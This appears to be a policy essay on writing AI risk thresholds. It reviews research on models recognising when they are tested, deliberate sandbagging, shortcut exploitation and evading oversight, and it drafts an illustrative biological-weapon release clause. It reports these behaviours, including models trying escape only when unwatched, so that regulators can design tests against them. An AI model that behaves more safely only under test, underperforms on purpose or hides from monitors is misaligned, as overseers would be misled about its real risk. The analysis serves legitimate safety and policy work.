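*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests, 746 transcripts and questions chosen to suit each model. The 12 models tested scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three large companies scored higher than its predecessors.

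Some of this may come from superficial clues. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

A model with an AUROC of 0.89 for telling tests from real use makes many mistakes, but it could still game a test the way Volkswagen's software did, by treating everything as a test until it has evidence otherwise. Suppose its ratings of tests and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width, and it drops its test behaviour only above a cutoff that one test in 100 would pass. It would still recognise about 28% of real use, or half if its AUROC were 0.95. These figures show what such a model could do if it acted on its ratings, which nobody has shown that these models do.

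Some models also mention that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases with such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. Other models rarely do this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes 3,000 samples from each of six models, of which more than 93.9% contained no sign of awareness. Yet the researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity. That activity might reflect only the style of the prompts, but a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview on the point that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

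### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise tests, and they list as an open problem whether models act on that recognition without prompting.

There is some evidence that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused harmful requests more often and got inflated safety scores. This is only an association, and it may arise because crude, obviously artificial requests are easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse.

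Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted the internal signals associated with thinking about tests. When they weakened these signals, the model carried out a harmful task it had previously refused in one example, but still refused in another. In a third example, the model switched from refusing to complying when they strengthened the signals. Models sometimes comply because they think a scenario is hypothetical. Awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a regulator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Li and colleagues report that changing such signals also affected safety-related behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card.

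Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would matter most for capability thresholds. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2025) that language models can do badly on selected tests when researchers instruct them to. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model could recognise a test of its hacking skills, fail on purpose, and lead the company to apply safeguards that are too weak. Extra training can reveal some hidden skills, but only where people already have good examples to train on. None of these studies shows a model hiding a dangerous skill from a company's real threshold test.

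Models can also score higher on a test than their ability warrants. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11 cybersecurity challenges it solved. Google DeepMind counted both as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

The same company tests whether its models could evade oversight. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four challenges that tested whether it could act without being noticed, and three of 11 that tested whether it could understand and use its own situation. These results are reassuring, but a model might also fail such challenges on purpose. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

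### Is a test-aware model like a defeat device?

Gasser and colleagues compare AI tests with the Volkswagen scandal. They see a risk that a developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently in tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars, or that a model could come to do this without anyone directing it.

The comparison holds when a model behaves differently if it detects a test. Repeating the same test then proves as little as putting a Volkswagen back on the rollers. Investigators learn more by changing the conditions. California's regulator changed the driving cycle, and Abdelnabi and Salem changed the model's awareness of being tested.

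The comparison with Volkswagen fails on who made the switch. Volkswagen's engineers chose the settings that detected the test, and investigators later found them in the software. A model might instead learn during training that caution is rewarded in situations that look like tests, without anyone writing a rule to that effect. An ordinary test leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it. The results affect the model when the developer trains it on them or picks the version with the best score. People are still involved, but they need not intend to cheat or know that the model has learned to.

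A law that punishes only intent to deceive could therefore miss the problem. The US definition of a defeat device would come closer to covering it, because the definition depends on whether a control works less well in normal use and does not mention intent. Proving that a control does so would be harder for an AI model, since its billions of parameters contain no labelled curves for an investigator to find.

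Another difference is that Volkswagen hid its software for years, whereas Anthropic published its own figures on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. A developer that measured such awareness and released the model anyway may not have intended to deceive anyone, but it knew that its safety scores might make the model look safer than it is. Its records could prove that knowledge much more easily than a motive.

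## How should an AI risk threshold be written?

Suppose a legislature wants to keep AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and a drafter proposes this rule:

> No model may be released that scores above 50% on test T.

T is a set of tasks that measures how much a model helps people with the work such a weapon would involve. The rule is short and easy to apply, but it leaves open all six routes to proxy satisfaction, so a developer could comply without making anyone safer. Eight changes would close most of these routes, and nearly all are based on rules for cars, factories or hospitals.

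### From a score to a harm

The first draft makes legality depend only on the score, so a model that scores 49% is lawful however dangerous it is. Similarly, a cladding panel could get a Class 0 rating even if its core burned readily. The draft also doesn't say who has to comply, so each party could assume that the duty was someone else's, as happened in New Zealand.

The second draft names the developer and the harm:

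> A developer must not release a model that materially increases the likelihood that someone will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people with a biological weapon. A score above 50% on test T creates a presumption that the model does so, but a lower score does not prove otherwise.

The EPA uses its carbon monoxide guideline in the same way. The figure of 50 people comes from California's law.

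The word "increases" requires a baseline to compare the model with. If that baseline includes other companies' models, every developer can cite a rival's model to argue that its own adds no risk. The July text of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), handles this well. It disregards information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model.

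"Materially" is still open to interpretation. A number would be clearer, but nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack, so nobody can say how much risk a given number would allow. Under the same bill, safeguards are judged by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is sensible in principle, but benefit forecasts are easy to inflate, and the possibility that a model might cure cancer could justify almost any risk. The illustrative clause leaves benefits out and requires the regulator to publish worked examples of what counts as material help.

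### Which uses count?

A rule about release does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, or one that is stolen. In her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

 

The third draft therefore covers internal use as well as release, and any use or misuse that the developer can reasonably foresee. It borrows from the US ban on defeat devices, which applies to any driving that a regulator could reasonably expect. The FRONTIER Act likewise covers a model's development, storage and use. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

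Models also change after testing, as Kingspan's insulation did. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer substantially modifies a model if it publishes the model's parameters, lets customers train it further or adds a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. The draft requires a new test before any such change. US medical device regulators offer a way to limit the burden of retesting. A company can submit a plan in advance that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will check each one, as Gasser and colleagues describe.

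This draft would make it hard to publish the parameters of a highly capable model, because the developer can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards and cannot recall the copies. A legislature should decide openly whether to restrict publication in this way, and not leave the question to how "foreseeable" is interpreted.

### How hard must the testers try?

A developer can still pass by testing with little effort, so the fourth draft requires testers to use a version of the model without safety training, give it suitable tools and further training, and state how many attempts they allowed. Their effort must at least match what a well-funded attacker could manage.

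The test for child-resistant packaging already has a simple form of elicitation, the demonstration that testers give after five minutes.

Testers must also register each test before they run it and report every result. Suppose a model's true success rate on tasks like those in T is 52%. On a test of 100 tasks, it has about a 38% chance of scoring 50% or less. If a developer tests five equally capable versions and the results are independent, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will pass.

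Nobody can prove that testers tried hard enough, and someone may find a better technique after release. The requirement sets a minimum level of effort, which the regulator can raise.

### Behaviour that depends on the test

Even thorough testers can be misled by a model that recognises them. The fifth draft adds:

> A developer must not release a model that appears materially safer when it detects signs of a test than it is in foreseeable use, whatever the cause of the difference.

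This wording adapts the definition of a defeat device. The words "whatever the cause" cover differences that a model learned in training without anyone planning them. The ban covers only differences that make a model look safer. A developer gains nothing when its model looks worse in the test, for example because the model treats a scenario as fictional and helps with a dangerous task.

Fining a developer for something it could not have known would be harsh, so the draft blocks the release in every case but limits fines to developers that knew of the difference or should have looked for it.

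A threshold that requires a model to behave the same whether or not it recognizes a test is hard to verify. Testers can give the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, or alter the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested, but neither method can yet rule out a difference in behavior.

### Who runs the test?

As written so far, the threshold would still let the developer hire whichever tester it prefers. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. These are good safeguards, but the developer still picks the auditor. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors often falsely reported compliance despite its safeguards.

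The sixth draft instead copies the arrangement researchers tested there. The regulator assigns the testing body, pays it from a levy on developers, and has a second body repeat a random sample of the tests.

Qualified testers are scarce. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's Code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage weakens this check. The field is also small enough that people move between AI companies and outside groups. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, one member of the paper's writing group had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

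### Tests the developer has not seen

A developer that knows T's tasks can train a model to fail or refuse them without removing the underlying skill. In the seventh draft, the testing body therefore draws some tasks at random from a pool and keeps them secret. This follows Bevan and Hood's advice to publish the procedure but not the details.

Suppose a model scores 40% on 200 published tasks and 55% on 100 unseen ones from the same pool. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

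If testers run secret tasks on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them, so the testing body has to keep writing new ones. That costs money and requires experts who can handle sensitive biology.

### Checking after release

Road tests of diesel cars revealed pollution that laboratory tests had not detected. But years without a biological attack prove little about safety, just as years without a cladding fire do. The eighth draft of the threshold therefore relies on warning signs.

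The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes three events that need not injure anyone: unauthorised access to a model's parameters, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. Illinois has a similar list, but it counts stolen parameters and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. A developer there would not have to report a theft under that heading if it had injured no one, even though the thief could use the model later.

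*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, points out that a developer can reduce reported escapes by making a model stop trying to escape, or by teaching it to try only when nobody is watching. Reports alone can therefore mislead, so testers should also check models in use. For example, if a developer predicts that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and testers send 500 disguised dangerous requests, about five should get through. If 15 do, the prediction is almost certainly wrong.

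Someone must also be able to investigate. In aviation, staff can report near misses confidentially and usually avoid discipline, and a separate board investigates crashes and can demand evidence. The Canary Institute found no such investigative power in the July bill.

### Who may change the threshold?

Google DeepMind rewrote its cyber threshold two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. The British government kept the Class 0 fire rating in its guidance for more than 20 years after a test wall burned violently. A rule for revising thresholds should prevent changes shortly before a release, and should also prevent a threshold from staying in place after a test shows it is inadequate.

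In the final draft, only the regulator can change T or its pass mark. If it does, it must publish its reasons and the same models' results on the old and new tests, so that outsiders can see whether the change improved the test or relaxed it. T expires after two years unless the regulator renews it. Gasser and colleagues recommend such sunset clauses because measures become less reliable as developers adapt to them.

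The ban on the harm does not expire. If test T lapses, the presumption applies to every covered model until the regulator adopts a new one. Otherwise a developer could benefit by delaying the replacement.

Existing bills and laws only partly address this problem. The FRONTIER Act would revoke an evaluator's licence if technology made its methods obsolete, and it requires a review of the compute threshold at least every two years. But officials could only raise that threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that more efficient training could produce riskier models below 10²⁶ operations, and a threshold that can only rise would never cover them. Both the bill and the Illinois law also let a developer change its own framework first and justify the change within 30 days.

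Two years is a guess. It is a long time in AI, but a test that changed every few months would leave developers unsure what to prepare for.

### What a safety case adds

Even with all these changes, someone still has to explain why a score on T shows that the model does not materially increase the danger. A safety case can provide that explanation. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

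For the biological threshold, the argument would need at least four supporting claims:

- An attacker could not get dangerous help from the model in a way that T fails to measure.
- The testers drew out at least as much help as an attacker could.
- The model did not behave differently because it recognised the test.
- The safeguards and the security around the model will hold.

The score supports none of these claims, so each needs its own evidence, such as a review by biologists for the first and attempted break-ins for the last.

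Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases. Most AI safety cases argue that a model is safe to release because testers found no problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests only confirm part of that. An AI developer could similarly show how it changed training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

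Safety cases can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. Some of the desktop studies that consultants wrote for untested cladding had this weakness. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI lacks. A safety case is therefore useful only if an independent reader can reject its argument.

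### Stopping when the assumptions fail

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a stricter rule. A developer that relies on tests would have to list and justify every assumption behind them, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the tests revealed unacceptable danger, or the experts found the justifications inadequate, development would stop.

They identify three assumptions behind testing an existing model: that the testers have considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers adequately elicited the model's abilities. Predicting the abilities of the next model requires seven more assumptions, including that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, early enough for testers to notice.

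Barnett and Thiergart want high-risk development to continue only if the assumptions very probably hold. This standard is demanding because even if someone is 95% sure of each of ten independent assumptions, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is human misuse. For models that act on their own, they see no current way to justify several of these assumptions. A regulator who agreed would have to halt the development of high-risk systems until the science improved.

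California used a milder form of this rule when it refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a better explanation, which stopped sales but not research. Under the illustrative clause, which follows California's approach, an unjustified assumption blocks release and internal use but not training or testing. Barnett and Thiergart could fairly reply that a dangerous model might escape during training.

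### The clause in full

**This is an illustration. No legislature or regulator has adopted it.**

> 1. **Harm.** A developer must not release a model, or use it internally except to test it, if this would materially increase the likelihood that someone will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people with a biological weapon. The baseline is the help available from sources other than AI models.
> 2. **Evidence.** A score above 50% on test T creates a presumption, which the developer may rebut, that paragraph 1 forbids the release or use. A lower score does not prove compliance.
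> 3. **Scope.** Paragraph 1 covers all reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse, theft and modification by others. A substantial modification requires a new test.
> 4. **Elicitation.** Testers must make at least as much effort as a well-funded attacker could, and must state the tools, training and attempts they used. They must register every test in advance and report every result.
> 5. **Test-dependent behaviour.** A developer must not release or internally use a model that appears materially safer when it detects signs of a test than it is in foreseeable use, whatever the cause. Fines apply only if the developer knew of the difference or should have discovered it.
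> 6. **Testing body.** The regulator assigns the testing body and pays it from a levy on developers. Payment does not depend on the result. A second body repeats a random share of the tests.
> 7. **Unseen tasks.** At least a third of the tasks must be new to the developer.
> 8. **Safety case.** The developer must submit a safety case that lists and justifies its assumptions. Release or internal use may not begin until the regulator accepts it. The developer may appeal.
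> 9. **After release.** The developer must report thefts, losses of control and serious safeguard failures within 72 hours, whether or not they cause harm. The regulator may investigate, and may suspend a model if the evidence contradicts its safety case.
> 10. **Revision.** Only the regulator may change test T or its pass mark, and it must publish its reasons and comparative results. T expires after two years unless renewed. If it expires, the presumption in paragraph 2 applies to every covered model. Paragraph 1 does not expire.

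The 50% mark is still arbitrary. Before using it, a regulator would need a risk model that links scores on T to the harm in paragraph 1.

### How far have regulators gone?

By December 2026, neither the EU nor any US state had adopted Barnett and Thiergart's rule. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its tests rest on sound assumptions. California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

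Proposals in Congress go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who tests | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
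| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR is closest to Barnett and Thiergart's proposal because it requires the developer to get permission before release. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the government could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bear the burden of proof. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

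### Procedures or fixed numbers?

Gasser and colleagues would object to relying heavily on a score. They want rules to set how people make decisions, who takes part and what counts as evidence of harm, because a process can adapt when a measure fails. They also want several measures that constrain one another, and several evaluators with different incentives. Their example is the Hubble telescope, whose mirror passed its tests because the testing instruments were wrong and nobody made an effective independent check.

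The cases support using several measures and revising them regularly. They give less support to replacing numbers with procedures. The US rule on welded track relied on each railway's own procedures, and drew the objection that the agency could not deal with a railway that ignored them. In New Zealand, building officials worked from broad aims with few numbers, and they approved walls that later rotted.

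Europe's diesel car rules suggest that it is better to separate a limit from the test used to measure it. Europe kept its NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre but added a road test, because the limit was sound and the way of measuring it was not. For the same reason, the illustrative clause lets the test T expire but keeps the description of the harm.

### Who should set the standard?

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 19 other organisations and five individuals wrote to the US Senate asking that government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also asked for compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

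*Trust but Verify* defends California's more gradual approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed, so the report recommends using companies' disclosures as evidence for later rules.

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which supports the coalition's argument because it shows that a company can drop a promise that becomes expensive. But a government standard can also fail, as Class 0 did. The coalition's proposed independent audits should therefore also check whether the standard itself works, even if the result could embarrass the government.

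### Vagueness, cost and weak regulators

Words such as "materially" and "foreseeable" invite litigation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a cybersecurity reporting law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Emissions law shows that a broad ban can work if firms must disclose doubtful designs and the regulator explains in advance how it interprets the ban. Even so, European courts spent years on the exception for protecting engines because its terms were left undefined. Worked examples and advance rulings would reduce the uncertainty, and limiting fines to developers at fault would make what remains fairer.

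California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 as too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A rule can limit the burden by covering only the largest firms. FRONTIER's top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, which the Canary Institute puts at roughly five companies. If testing cost such a firm $50 million a year, that would be at most 1.5% of its average development spending. Delays could cost the firm more than the testing, and the public would wait longer for useful models. New Zealand's lighter building rules may have made construction cheaper for everyone, but they left a minority of owners with ruinous repair bills.

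The most serious objection is that the regulator may be too weak to run such a system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill established its main regulator in a single line of definitions. The sponsors responded by relying on private evaluators, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called more agile than a federal regulator. But New Zealand's councils also relied on private appraisals, and the buildings still leaked.

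A rule can help a weak regulator by funding its work and by setting what happens when it is late. Illinois funds the work through a levy that makes developers cover the state agency's administrative costs. On lateness, the Institute for Security and Technology criticises an OpenAI proposal under which a developer could release its model if the government missed its testing deadline. That default would favour the developer whenever the regulator is short of staff. Under the illustrative clause, the developer has to wait, as Volkswagen did for its certificates. An underfunded regulator could then hold up safe models for months, so a legislature that makes developers wait also has to fund enough testers.
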